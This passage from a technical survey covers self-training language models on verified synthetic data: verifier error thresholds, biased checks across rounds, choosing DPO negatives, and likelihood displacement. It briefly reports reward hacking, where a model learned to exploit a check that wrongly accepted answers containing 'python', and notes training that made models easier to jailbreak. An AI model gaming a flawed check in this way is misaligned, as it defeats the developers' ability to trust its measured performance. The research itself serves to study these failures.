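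If the check accepts 90% of correct labels (φ = 0.9) and 30% of wrong ones (ψ = 0.3), the threshold error rate p\* is 0.75. Training therefore succeeds when the generator's error rate p is 0.6, where two thirds of the accepted labels are correct, and fails when p is 0.8, where only 43% are correct. Without a check, φ equals ψ, so p\* is 0.5. If the check never accepts a wrong label, p\* is 1, so any generator that is sometimes right is good enough.

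The change is less abrupt with limited data. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, a model trained with a weak check did best with about 10,000 accepted examples and got worse with more.

### Tests on eigenvalues and news summaries

Feng and colleagues then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on 200,000 examples to predict the five eigenvalues of a 5-by-5 matrix. When it chose the most probable token at each step, its answer was correct to within 1% 20.2% of the time. The model often failed to identify correct answers it had produced. When a search produced 50 candidates, at least one was correct 60.4% of the time, but the candidate the model rated most probable was correct only 19.2% of the time.

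The next experiment trained new models on up to 10 million answers accepted by simulated checks, which passed every correct answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones. Without a check, the new model did worse than the generator, even with 50 times as much training data. With a perfect check, accuracy nearly doubled.

The new models overtook the generator at a p\* of about 0.65. Feng and colleagues describe this as close to the generator's error rate, as the theorem predicts, but the generator's accuracy of 20.2% implies an error rate of about 80%. At that accuracy, only about a third of the accepted answers were correct when training began to help. One likely reason it helped anyway is that many wrong answers were close to correct, since 66.9% of the generator's answers were within 2% of the truth.

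The second test used news summaries, with Llama-2-7B as the generator. Each selector kept between an eighth and a half of the generator's summaries, and a fresh copy of Llama-2 was trained on those. Selecting by word overlap with the human-written summaries worked best. Selecting the summaries to which the generator assigned the highest probability also produced a better model than the generator. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2 but was a worse selector, hardly better than choosing at random.

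Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-3's probabilities were less closely related to Llama-2's output, and that self-selection favours examples that are easy to learn. But Llama-3 only supplied probabilities, so the result doesn't show that a stronger model judges poorly when prompted to look for mistakes. Self-selection also benefited from new material, because the generator had trained on only an eighth of the articles.

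### What carries over to free-form text

The precision formula applies to any output that is either right or wrong, regardless of the model, but the threshold of one half does not generalize.

The linear classifier always gives the more common label, whereas a language model that perfectly imitated its training data would be right as often as the data. At p = 0.8, the example check produces data that are 43% correct. This is beyond the breakdown point, but imitating the data would still raise the model's accuracy from 20% to 43%. By this reasoning, filtering helps whenever φ is greater than ψ, provided the gain exceeds what the model loses by training on generated data.

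Wrong text answers differ from one another, so the right answer can be the most common one even when most answers are wrong. But if a model makes the same mistake on a problem nearly every time and the check passes it, most of the training examples for that problem will be wrong, even if 90% of the whole dataset is correct.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, tested the threshold on generated code. They trained Qwen3-4B on 1,300 of its own programs plus a fixed set of reference solutions, and varied only the share of the programs that passed every test. Compared with the starting model, accuracy on new problems changed as follows:

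| Correct share of the generated programs | Gain in pass@1 (points) |
|---|---|
| 100% | +7.39 |
| 87.5% | +6.32 |
| 75% | +5.37 |
| 50% | +3.59 |
| 25% | +1.89 |

The gain was almost exactly proportional to the correct share, with no abrupt change at one half. In a related comparison, training on programs that each failed at least one test left pass@1 unchanged, although the model solved fewer problems within eight attempts. The damage may have been limited because the reference solutions were always present, whereas the theorem assumes none, and because many "wrong" programs were partly right. Programs that passed at least half the tests, but not all, still added 2.11 points.

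False acceptances did far more harm than false rejections. Replacing a quarter of the correct programs with wrong ones lowered the score by 1.58 points. Hiding three quarters of the correct programs for each problem made no measurable difference, as long as the number of accepted programs stayed the same. However, that experiment kept every problem in the data, and a strict check may remove some problems entirely.

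False rejections are also cheap only if nobody trains on the failures. When Zhou and colleagues switched to online reinforcement learning, which penalizes rejected answers, false rejections pushed the model away from correct programs. The same can happen with preference pairs, because a correct answer that the check rejects can become a negative. The share of rejected outputs that really are wrong is:

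$$\frac{p\,(1-\psi)}{p\,(1-\psi) + (1-p)(1-\varphi)}$$

With the example check, 91% of rejected answers are actually wrong when the model is wrong 60% of the time, but only 64% are when it is wrong 20% of the time. As the model improves, a larger share of the rejected answers are correct.

For graded text such as summaries, Feng and colleagues give each output a correctness score from 0 to 1, so precision becomes the average score of the accepted outputs. This is a reasonable way to rank checks before training, and p\* tracked the final results in their experiments. But a score of one half has no special meaning. Even their fine-tuned Llama-3 averaged only 34.5 out of 100 for word overlap with the human-written summaries, so requiring scores above one half would reject much useful data.

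The two rates also don't show which wrong outputs pass, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that this matters more than how many do. A model can learn to trigger a consistent flaw in the check, but not a random one. In one reinforcement learning experiment they cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another, the check wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct check.

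### Repeated retraining with a biased check

A check is biased if its errors lean consistently in one direction. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when a model trains against such a check round after round. The analysis uses linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs, but the simpler problem of estimating a single average is enough to show the main idea.

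Suppose the true average is 10 and a model's first estimate, from a few real observations, is 9. The model generates a very large number of values around 9, with a standard deviation of 2. The check accepts values between 8 and 13, a range centred on 10.5, which is 0.5 too high. The check rejects more low values than high ones, so the accepted values average 9.9, which becomes the new estimate. The next rounds give 10.2 and 10.4, and the estimate settles at 10.5. The first round cut the error from 1 to about 0.1, and the later rounds raised it to 0.5.

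Whether one round helps on average depends on a trade between bias and variance. Let n₀ be the number of real observations, n₁ the number of accepted synthetic ones, and σ² the variance of the noise. The expected squared error starts at σ²/n₀, and after one round it is approximately:

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{m_2}{n_1} + m_1^2 + \frac{m_2^2 + m_1 m_3}{n_0}\right)$$

After the check cuts off its tails, the noise around the true value, in units of σ, has mean m₁ and variance m₂, and m₃ measures how lopsided it is. The first term is sampling noise, which shrinks as the model generates more data. The second is the check's bias, and the last is what remains of the random error in the original estimate.

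If the check is unbiased, m₁ and m₃ are zero, and because m₂ is always below 1, a round with enough synthetic data reduces the error. A biased check adds m₁², which no amount of data removes, so a better starting model needs a less biased check to improve. In the example, m₁ is about 0.15 and m₂ about 0.42. With 10 real observations, the typical error would fall from 0.6 to about 0.4, but with 100 it would rise from 0.2 to 0.3. The proof covers only 100 observations or more, so the result for 10 is a rough guide.

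An experiment with handwritten digits fits this. For a generator trained on 500 real images, filtering its outputs with a network trained on many more real images led to improvement. When the generator was initially trained on all 60,000 images, filtering kept it from getting worse but did not improve it.

Over many rounds, the regression estimate converges to the centre of the check's accepted range, provided the number of accepted samples keeps growing. A stricter check speeds up convergence but doesn't change the final estimate. The estimate converges to the true value only if the check is unbiased, and this takes more than one round because each round removes only part of the remaining error. If the check has a limit on only one side, its accepted range has no centre. For example, if it rejected only values above 13, the estimate would drift downwards indefinitely.

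*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies the tolerance of an unbiased check, which accepts any output within a set distance of the exact answer. When training updates only some of the model's coefficients, tightening the tolerance first lowers the error and then raises it, because fewer examples pass and the frozen coefficients keep their original errors.

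Some randomness in generation also helps. With too little, the outputs that pass are mostly answers to questions the model already handles well, so training on them teaches it little. With more, some outputs pass because a random deviation cancelled the model's error, and training on these moves the model towards the truth. Too much randomness raises the error again. Sheen and Zhou found the same pattern when predicting human ratings of how similar two sentences are, where intermediate levels of both tolerance and randomness worked best.

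When the tolerance is well below the noise, each round of full training shrinks the starting error by at least a fixed factor, down to a floor that depends on the number of samples. With a loose tolerance, progress is slow, and the number of rounds needed grows at least as fast as the square of the ratio of tolerance to noise.

These results apply to models with a single true set of coefficients. Yi and colleagues point out that language may have no such "true model" to converge to. They retrained a small language model on its own news summaries for 15 rounds, and its scores rose and then levelled off. But the filter compared each summary with a human-written one, so the experiment does not show what would happen with a biased judge.

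For text, the nearest equivalent of the check's centre is the set of mistakes it cannot detect. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes self-training as removing the errors a verifier can detect and keeping the ones it can't. Suppose the example check is applied to a model that starts out 40% correct and learns to imitate the accepted data exactly. If the check passes a random 30% of wrong outputs, the accepted data are 67% correct in the first round, 86% in the second and 95% in the third. Suppose instead that it passes only one kind of mistake, which initially makes up 30% of the wrong outputs, and passes it every time. The accepted data are again 67% correct in the first round, but fall to 64% in the second and 62% in the third, because the check still rejects a tenth of the correct outputs and none of the remaining wrong ones. Both checks have the same φ and ψ at the start,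 so an audit also needs to record whether the wrong outputs that pass share a mistake.

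## Choosing the weaker outputs used as negatives

The obvious choice of negative is one of the model's own failed attempts, because sampling has already produced it and it contains a mistake the model actually makes. A team can also use an answer from a smaller or earlier model, add errors to a correct answer, or train a generator to write wrong answers that look right.

### How many prompts yield a pair

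Suppose the model passes a prompt with probability q and the check makes no errors. The chance that eight samples contain both a pass and a failure is

$$1 - q^8 - (1-q)^8$$

because q⁸ is the chance of eight passes and (1 − q)⁸ the chance of eight failures.

| Pass rate q | Both outcomes in 8 samples | Both outcomes in 32 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 15% | 48% |
| 0.10 | 57% | 97% |
| 0.50 | 99% | 100% |
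| 0.95 | 34% | 81% |
| 0.99 | 8% | 28% |

The model's own attempts therefore supply pairs mainly for problems of medium difficulty. At a pass rate of 2%, the missing answer is usually the correct one, and a weaker model is unlikely to provide it. At 95%, the missing answer is an incorrect one, which a weaker model can provide. For example, if a smaller model passes the same prompt 60% of the time, eight of its answers will include at least one failure 98% of the time.

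That figure depends on checking the smaller model's answers. A simpler method skips this check, takes one answer from each model, and assumes that the larger model's is better. With pass rates of 95% and 60% and independent errors, 38% of such pairs rank a right answer above a wrong one. In 57% both answers are right, in 2% both are wrong, and in 3% the wrong answer is ranked above the right one. So in most pairs, the model learns to prefer one correct answer to another because of differences that nobody selected, such as length or layout.

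Labels that rank a larger model's answer above a smaller model's get noisier as the two models get closer in ability. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) audited seven such pairings. The larger model was right more often by about 14 to 16 percentage points on search tasks, but only by 6 to 8 on reasoning. This lead equals the share of pairs where only the larger model is right minus the share where only the smaller one is. If the larger model were right 60% of the time and the smaller one 53%, with independent errors, the labels would rank 28% of pairs correctly and 21% backwards.

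### Preferring a model's answers to a smaller model's

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested whether unchecked pairs like these still work. They hypothesized that the difference in quality within a pair, the "delta", can improve a model even when the better answer is no better than what the model already writes.

In the experiment closest to self-training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct each answered 50,000 varied prompts, and the 8B model then trained on both sets of answers. Nobody verified the 8B model's answers, and the prompts were not limited to easy ones.

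| Training of the 8B model | Average of 8 benchmarks | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 83.7 | 43.0 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 | 82.9 | 42.2 |
| DPO, own answers over the 3B model's | 64.3 | 84.2 | 43.5 |
| DPO, the 3B model's answers over its own | 63.2 | 83.4 | 42.3 |

A gain of 0.4 points is small, although seven of the eight benchmarks improved. Training with the order reversed, using the same answers and loss, gave a score 1.1 points lower, so DPO training alone does not explain the gain.

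In a toy experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4, but DPO preferring three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings in both answers left it almost unchanged at 6.1. From the pairs preferring three headings to two, the model had learned to use more headings, but not how many to use.

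The next test used only answers worse than those of the model being trained. Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback, a public set of ranked model answers, and removed the answers from models rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B. SFT on the better answer in each remaining pair lowered the 3B model's average from 57.8 to 54.0 and the 8B model's from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same pairs instead raised the averages to 59.0 and 64.5.

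### Matching Tülu 3 with small models

Geng and colleagues then tried the idea at full scale, using the starting model and prompts from Tülu 3, an openly documented model. Tülu 3's developers had collected answers to 271,000 prompts from many strong models and had GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead took both answers in each pair from small models and always labelled the larger model's answer as better. Generating the data took about 6% of the original computation.

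| DPO data | Average score of the model writing the positives | Trained model, average of 11 benchmarks | Trained model, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 83.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 | 84.2 |

The best small pairing performed as well as the original data. Its averages include some ordinary distillation, because Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on MATH and the starting model only 31.2. The GSM8K result with Llama is harder to attribute to distillation, because Llama 3.2 3B scored slightly below the starting model on that test (75.7 against 76.0), yet its answers helped raise the score by 5.5 points.

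The size-based label agreed with GPT-4o's preference on 80.5% of pairs. Relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size-based labels, so the disagreements did no visible harm on these benchmarks.

But a larger model can be worse in some respects. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak (to trick into answering harmful requests) than the 1.5B model, and training on that pairing lowered the average score for jailbreak resistance from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suspect that these pairs taught the model to be easier to jailbreak. That can be only part of the explanation, because two other datasets with the same prompts also lowered the score. The original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1, and the Llama pairing lowered it to 82.0 even though the larger Llama is harder to jailbreak than the smaller one.

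Geng and colleagues tested how large the gap between positives and negatives must be by pairing seven Qwen 2.5 models in all 21 combinations and having GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. The trained model improved as the average gap widened to about 0.55 points, but wider gaps brought no further improvement. Once the positives were about as good as the answers of the model being trained, better positives added little, which is encouraging for self-training.

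Two combinations made the trainee worse. Both paired preferred answers from the 72B model with negatives from another large model (32B or 14B), so the negatives were far better than anything the trainee could write. During training, the trainee became less likely to produce either answer in these pairs, and Geng and colleagues suggest that it was unlearning good behaviour. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* reports that pairing answers from a 7B search model with those of its 3B sibling did not improve a stronger student. The paper suggests this was because the two siblings had trained on tasks of different difficulty and so differed in unhelpful ways.

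### Why two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their result for logistic regression. Each model can be pictured as an arrow of length one in a space with many dimensions, and the true rule as another, θ\*. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and θ\*. The cosine of that angle, α, is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that guesses. The part of the model's arrow perpendicular to θ\*, e, represents its errors. The subscripts 0, c and r stand for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher.

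Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves its arrow, on average, in the direction θ_c − θ_r, which equals (α_c − α_r)θ\* + (e_c − e_r). The first part points towards the truth whenever the better teacher really is better, however bad both are. The second part is leftover error. The student starts to improve if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\; e_0\cdot(e_c-e_r)$$

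The right-hand side is large only when the leftover error lines up with the student's own errors. Unrelated errors are almost perpendicular in a space with many dimensions, so the right-hand side is usually close to zero. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs satisfy the condition once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Training also has to stop before the leftover error builds up.

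Self-training violates the assumption of unrelated errors, because the student is its own better teacher. Replacing α_c with α₀ and e_c with e₀ turns the condition into

$$\alpha_0\; e_0\cdot e_r \;>\; \alpha_r(1-\alpha_0^2)$$

If the weaker model's errors are unrelated to the student's, the left-hand side is about zero, so a weaker model that does better than guessing makes the student worse. With a student at 80% and a weaker model at 70%, the cosine between their errors must exceed about 0.53 for the student to improve. The ideal weaker model makes the same mistakes as the student, but exaggerated. This is a reason to take negatives from a smaller model in the same family or an earlier training checkpoint rather than from an unrelated model, though language models are far from linear classifiers.

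### Unchecked pairs against verified pairs

Geng and colleagues mostly measured general abilities. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning in *Decomposing the Delta*, where they trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on two kinds of pair. The first kind ranked answers to maths problems from the 7B s1 model above those from the 3B version, without checking either. The second kind used two answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, and an automatic check confirmed that the positive was right and the negative wrong. SFT made the Nemotron model worse when it used the 7B model's answers and better when it used DeepSeek-R1's, but DPO improved it by similar amounts with either kind of pair.

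This does not show that verification is unnecessary, because both the generators and the checking differed. DeepSeek-R1's failures may be well-written solutions with a single error, and Geng and colleagues had already seen harm from negatives that were much better than the outputs of the model being trained.

A second experiment used a single generator, a 4B Nemotron model, to write all the answers to one set of 3,500 problems. The researchers then trained the 8B model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, testing each possible combination of right and wrong. The starting model scored about 71.1% on maths. Preferring right answers over wrong ones gave the best result, 73.0%, and preferring one wrong answer over another gave the worst, 71.9%. Preferring one right answer over another, and even preferring wrong answers over right ones, gave results between these.

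Lee, Zhou and colleagues conclude that most of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. The wrong-over-right result fits that explanation poorly, since there is no obvious reason for wrong solutions to contain better reasoning than correct ones. It also contradicts the reversed-order result with Llama, where the trained model got worse. A simpler reading is that about 0.8 points of the gain came from DPO training on maths solutions of any kind, and that correct labels added at most 1.1 points. Verified pairs are still the better choice where solutions can be checked, but their advantage in this experiment was only modest.

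### Cutting a failed solution at its first fatal step

A failed solution usually contains some correct steps, and DPO on whole solutions makes those steps less likely too. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, were among the first to measure the harm. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems and solutions in the style of GSM8K and MATH, and fine-tuned 7B models on datasets of increasing size. This let them express the benefit of any other method as the amount of extra data needed to match it.

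Training on the model's own correct solutions to the same problems improved performance as much as doubling the data, partly because solutions in a model's own style are easier for it to learn. Even with one solution per problem, the model scored more than a percentage point higher when trained on its own solutions than when trained on those of the stronger models. Adding more of its own solutions for the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it lowered performance.

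Setlur and colleagues found that ordinary DPO pairs, which match a correct solution with an arbitrary incorrect one, did not improve on the fine-tuned model as the number of problems grew, even with β tuned. When they instead cut off each incorrect solution at the step that made it fail, the gain was equivalent to using eight times as much data. The loss may partly explain why ordinary pairs did not help, since Pang and colleagues got good results from such pairs after adding a supervised term on the correct solution.

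To find the step where a failed solution goes wrong, the model writes several continuations from the end of each step. Setlur and colleagues estimate the chance that at least one of five continuations reaches the right answer, and cut the solution after the first step where this chance is lowest. The shortened solution is the negative, and a complete correct solution is the positive.

A failed solution to the clips problem says 48 in April, then 48 × 2 = 96 in May, then 144 in total. Suppose half of the continuations succeed after the first step, but only 5% after the second. The chance that at least one of five succeeds drops from 97% to 23%, so the negative ends with the doubling. Ending there removes the final addition, which was correct given the numbers before it. The correct first step stays in the negative, but if the positive opens with the same words, their contributions to the DPO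 loss cancel out.

A step's *advantage* is the change it causes in the chance of success, which is −0.74 for the doubling. Setlur and colleagues analyze an idealized version of the method in which both answers share every step before the one that differs. They prove that this version has the same optimum as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by exp(advantage/β). Training then assigns credit and blame to single steps instead of whole solutions.

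The same procedure removes *spurious steps*, which are wrong or irrelevant steps in solutions that still end correctly. In one problem, Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet and receives $45 more. An accepted solution included the wrong step that she needed 100 × 2 = 200 dollars, but then halved 100 and reached the correct answer of $5. RFT on this solution makes the wrong step more likely, and on another problem the model may not recover from it. Such a step can be detected because many continuations from it go wrong. When it appears in a failed attempt, the attempt is cut at that step and DPO makes the step less likely.

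To test this, Setlur and colleagues inserted such steps into the training solutions. RFT on these solutions made the model worse than it was before training. Training with incorrect solutions cut off at their first error as negatives then improved accuracy by more than 6%. A fuller version of the method also cuts correct solutions at their weakest step and uses the shortened solutions as negatives. This reduced errors on MATH further at every dataset size.

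The method works only if some continuations fail. In a path-finding task, it worked well when it started from a lightly trained model but gave no gain when it started from an overtrained one. The overtrained model had memorized the training problems, so its continuations nearly always succeeded and the success rate barely differed between steps. The method also takes a lot of compute. Sampling five continuations per step for eight failed solutions of six steps each means generating 240 partial solutions for a single problem.

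### Corrupted answers and plausible ones

When a task has a known correct output, a program can produce negatives by altering that output. *DIARC* (Yang, Li and Wang, 2026) did this for ARC, a family of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. Some negatives were the correct grid with a simple distortion, such as a sideways shift, thinner shapes or changes to 5% of the cells. Others came from reversing or editing the rule, so that the grid followed a similar but wrong one.

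Across three models and six benchmarks, DPO on these pairs gained an average of 2.48 points over SFT, but that average uses whichever kind of corruption scored best for each model and benchmark. Each kind of corruption alone gained between 1.7 and 2.0 points, averaged over five of the benchmarks. Corrupting an output takes little effort and guarantees that the negative is wrong, but the model may never make such mistakes itself.

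Plausible negatives take more work to produce. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7B model to write maths solutions that look sound but end in a wrong answer. The model received the highest reward for well-formatted solutions with wrong answers, with bonuses when other models rated the reasoning highly. It learned to make errors of knowledge, such as misquoting a theorem, whereas ordinary failures more often contain errors of logic. The paper then used DPO to train three models that had already been through online reinforcement learning, with each model's own correct solutions as positives. The table gives mean scores across seven tests.

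| Model | After reinforcement learning | Then DPO with ordinary failures | Then DPO with plausible negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Using ordinary failures as negatives made every model worse, while using plausible negatives improved every model slightly, by 0.3 to 0.6 points. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 2.03%, but its results do not support that figure. Its printed averages are also too low because they divide the sum of seven scores by eight. Some of the gain comes from very few problems. The 7B model's increase from 11.0 to 14.7 on AIME 2024 amounts to about one more problem solved out of 30, and its scores on two other maths tests fell.

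*Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (Lu, Zhu and Yu, 2026) selects near misses from existing solutions instead of generating them. In a typical near miss, the solver correctly works out that discounted notebooks cost $10.80, then subtracts the undiscounted $12 from a $20 bill. An automatic scorer filtered about 600,000 solutions down to roughly 10,000 pairs, discarding negatives that were completely off track. Three models of 1.5 billion parameters scored 2.4 to 3.0 points higher on MATH and 1.6 to 3.0 points higher on GSM8K when trained on these pairs than when trained on randomly chosen pairs of right and wrong solutions. Training on the random pairs lowered all three models' MATH scores.

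The differences are several times larger than the variation between repeated runs, so the improvement looks real. Its cause is less certain, because the scorer also picked cleaner positives, the loss gave more weight to pairs with worse errors, and no run changed only the closeness of the negatives.

### Are closer negatives better?

The last two experiments are the main evidence for the claim that a model learns more from a negative that closely resembles a correct answer. Other results suggest otherwise. In the experiments with 21 Qwen pairings, widening the quality gap helped up to a point and did no harm beyond it. Lee, Zhou and colleagues had a judging model rate the reasoning in 16,500 pairs and kept the 5,000 with the widest gap. On hard maths problems, training on these pairs scored within 0.65 points of training on the full set. This shows that wide gaps are enough, but without a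 comparison to 5,000 close pairs it doesn't show that they are best. Setlur and colleagues report that pairing the solutions whose wording differed most worked better than random pairing, though not as well as cutting at the fatal step.

On the ARC puzzles, negatives that followed a subtly wrong rule had no consistent advantage over crude distortions. One model scored 60.25% with the best rule-based negatives and 61.50% with the best distortion. Another scored half a point higher with the rule-based negatives, and the third scored the same with either. With 400 puzzles, these differences amount to at most five puzzles.

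Part of the conflict comes from using "close" for different things. A first-error negative can share its opening with the positive and still be far worse, because almost no continuation after the error succeeds. Such a pair shows the model where it went wrong. Two answers can also be close in quality, which makes it easy to rank them in the wrong order. When Di and colleagues stopped requiring plausible negatives to have wrong answers, the average on five maths tests fell from 34.5 to 27.0, below the untrained model's 33.3.

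Searching for plausible negatives also makes the verifier's mistakes more harmful. With the example check from the previous section and a model that is right 80% of the time, 8 of every 22 rejected answers are correct. Most of those 8 will be among the rejected answers that look most like good solutions. If a plausibility filter keeps 7 of the correct answers and 5 of the wrong ones, 7 of the 12 negatives are correct answers that training will make the model less likely to produce. Near misses are therefore safest with a check that almost never rejects correct work, such as a reliable answer key. With a noisier check, a clearly worse answer is the better negative.

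## Training on the pairs

Once a team has its pairs, it has to choose a loss. The simplest loss does not use the negatives. The others differ mainly in how strongly they reduce the probability of the negatives and how they keep this from damaging the rest of the model.

### Supervised training, then DPO

SFT on the positives alone, called rejection fine-tuning (RFT), has few settings to get wrong and can't teach the model to avoid correct answers that the check wrongly rejected. It is a sensible first step, especially when the model doesn't yet write in the required format or the check rejects many correct answers. But right and wrong solutions to a problem share most of their wording, so training on the right ones tends to make the wrong ones more likely too. In Pang and colleagues' runs, SFT on the positives also raised the probability of the negatives.

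Running DPO after SFT uses the failures as well. *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation* (Leang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) sorts problems between the two stages. Two GPT-4o models answer each problem, and Lean checks a formal version of each answer. If both pass, the answers go to SFT, so an easy problem with no failures is still used. If only one passes, the two answers form a DPO pair, and if both fail, the problem is dropped. Training on 3,508 problems raised Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score from 82.4% to 83.8% but lowered Mistral-7B's from 37.4% to 36.5%. Since GPT-4o wrote the answers, this is distillation, so the rule for sorting problems is more useful here than the scores.

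When a model trains on its own outputs, SFT can account for most of the improvement. In *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to translate maths problems into Lean, check each attempt with a compiler and two judging models, and revise it. After initial training on examples from Claude, repeated SFT on the model's own successes raised the share of statements passing both checks from 42.4% to 63.9% on CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. DPO then raised it to 65.4%, and added less than a percentage point on two other benchmarks.

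DPO had a narrower purpose in that pipeline, which was to correct the model's tendency to sometimes repeat the same error through several revisions. In each pair, the preferred attempt had at least three fewer revisions than the rejected one. This is a good use of a separate DPO stage because the model has already learned the task through SFT, and the pairs can target a specific remaining fault.

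### Why DPO can make the positive less likely

Let m be the margin, which is the positive's log-ratio minus the negative's. Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the positive's and the negative's log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[g^+ - g^-\big]$$

The factor σ(−βm) starts at one half and shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs the model already ranks correctly have less effect. In the bracket, one term raises the positive's probability and an equally weighted term lowers the negative's. This does not guarantee that the positive ends up more probable than it was at the start.

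Suppose that β is 0.1, and the positive's log-probability drops by 2 while the negative's drops by 9. The margin is then 7, and the loss falls from 0.693 to −log σ(0.7) = 0.403, even though the positive has become about seven times (e²) less likely.

This could not happen if each answer had its own independent parameter, because lowering the negative would then free up probability for everything else. In a language model, all answers share the same weights. A small training step changes the positive's log-probability in proportion to

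$$\lVert g^+\rVert^2 - g^+\!\cdot g^-$$

The first term pushes the positive up directly. The second is the side effect of pushing the negative down, and it is large when the two answers depend on the weights in similar ways. If ‖g⁺‖² is 1, g⁺·g⁻ is 3 and ‖g⁻‖² is 12, the positive falls by 2 units for every 9 that the negative falls, as in the example above. The side effect can get worse during training, because the negative's gradient tends to grow as its tokens become less likely.

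Researchers call this *likelihood displacement*. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, which may be better or worse. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues found that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over others, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They traced the effect to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations, and removing those pairs made the drop smaller.

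A modest fall in the positive's log-probability can be harmless. Any particular wording of a solution is very unlikely to begin with, and the probability may have moved to other correct wordings. The loss doesn't show whether the fall is harmful, so a team should log the positive's log-probability separately and measure the model's accuracy on problems outside the training set.

### Adding a supervised term on the positive

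The usual fix is to train on both losses at once. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, by Pang and colleagues, uses

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{|y^+|}$$

where |y⁺| is the positive's length in tokens and α sets the strength of the supervised term. The DPO part separates the two answers, and the added term penalizes any fall in the positive.

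After one round of training on GSM8K, the combined loss reached 73.1% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for SFT on the positives, 61.8% for DPO alone, and 60.3% for DPO after SFT. Over several rounds, the combined loss also raised accuracy from 12.5% to 20.8% on MATH and from 77.8% to 86.7% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The combined loss is the most reasonable default for verified pairs drawn from the model's own samples.

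Guo and colleagues added the same kind of supervised term to keep the positive's implied reward, which is β times its log-ratio, from declining. They set β to 0.1 and α to 0.3, but their formula doesn't divide the term by length, so the same α would have a much smaller effect in one that does. At the start of training with β at 0.1, DPO's weight on the positive's log-probability is 0.05. An undivided supervised term with α at 0.3 adds 0.3, while a length-divided term with α at 1 adds only 0.005 for a 200-token answer. Even the smaller term becomes more important later, because DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows and the supervised term's weight does not.

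The combined loss also works when a positive has to be better than another valid answer. In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite Lean proofs that were already correct. In some pairs, the positive was a valid, improved proof and the negative was a failure. In others, both proofs were improvements, and the positive was the larger one. The model wrote 16 versions of each test proof and was scored on the best valid one. The average number of proof steps saved was 0.24 before training and peaked at 0.33 after three rounds.

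However, rewarding improvement also made the selected rewrites less likely to compile. When the goal was to cite fewer named lemmas, the share of theorems with an improved proof rose from 3.7% for the original model to 10.6% after two rounds, but the share whose selected rewrite compiled fell from 75.4% to 46.4%. Ahuja and colleagues attribute this to bolder edits, which help more when they work but fail more often.

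Other fixes change the loss or the data. *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty inside the DPO loss that applies only when the positive becomes less likely than under the reference model. A team can also drop pairs whose answers are nearly identical, or cut the negative off at its first fatal step, so that the loss doesn't penalize text that was fine.

### Weighting answers by their reward

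A reward-weighted loss treats each answer separately, so it can also use problems that yield no pair. The obvious version multiplies every answer's log-probability by a reward r, positive for a pass and negative for a failure:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{naive}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[r\,\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

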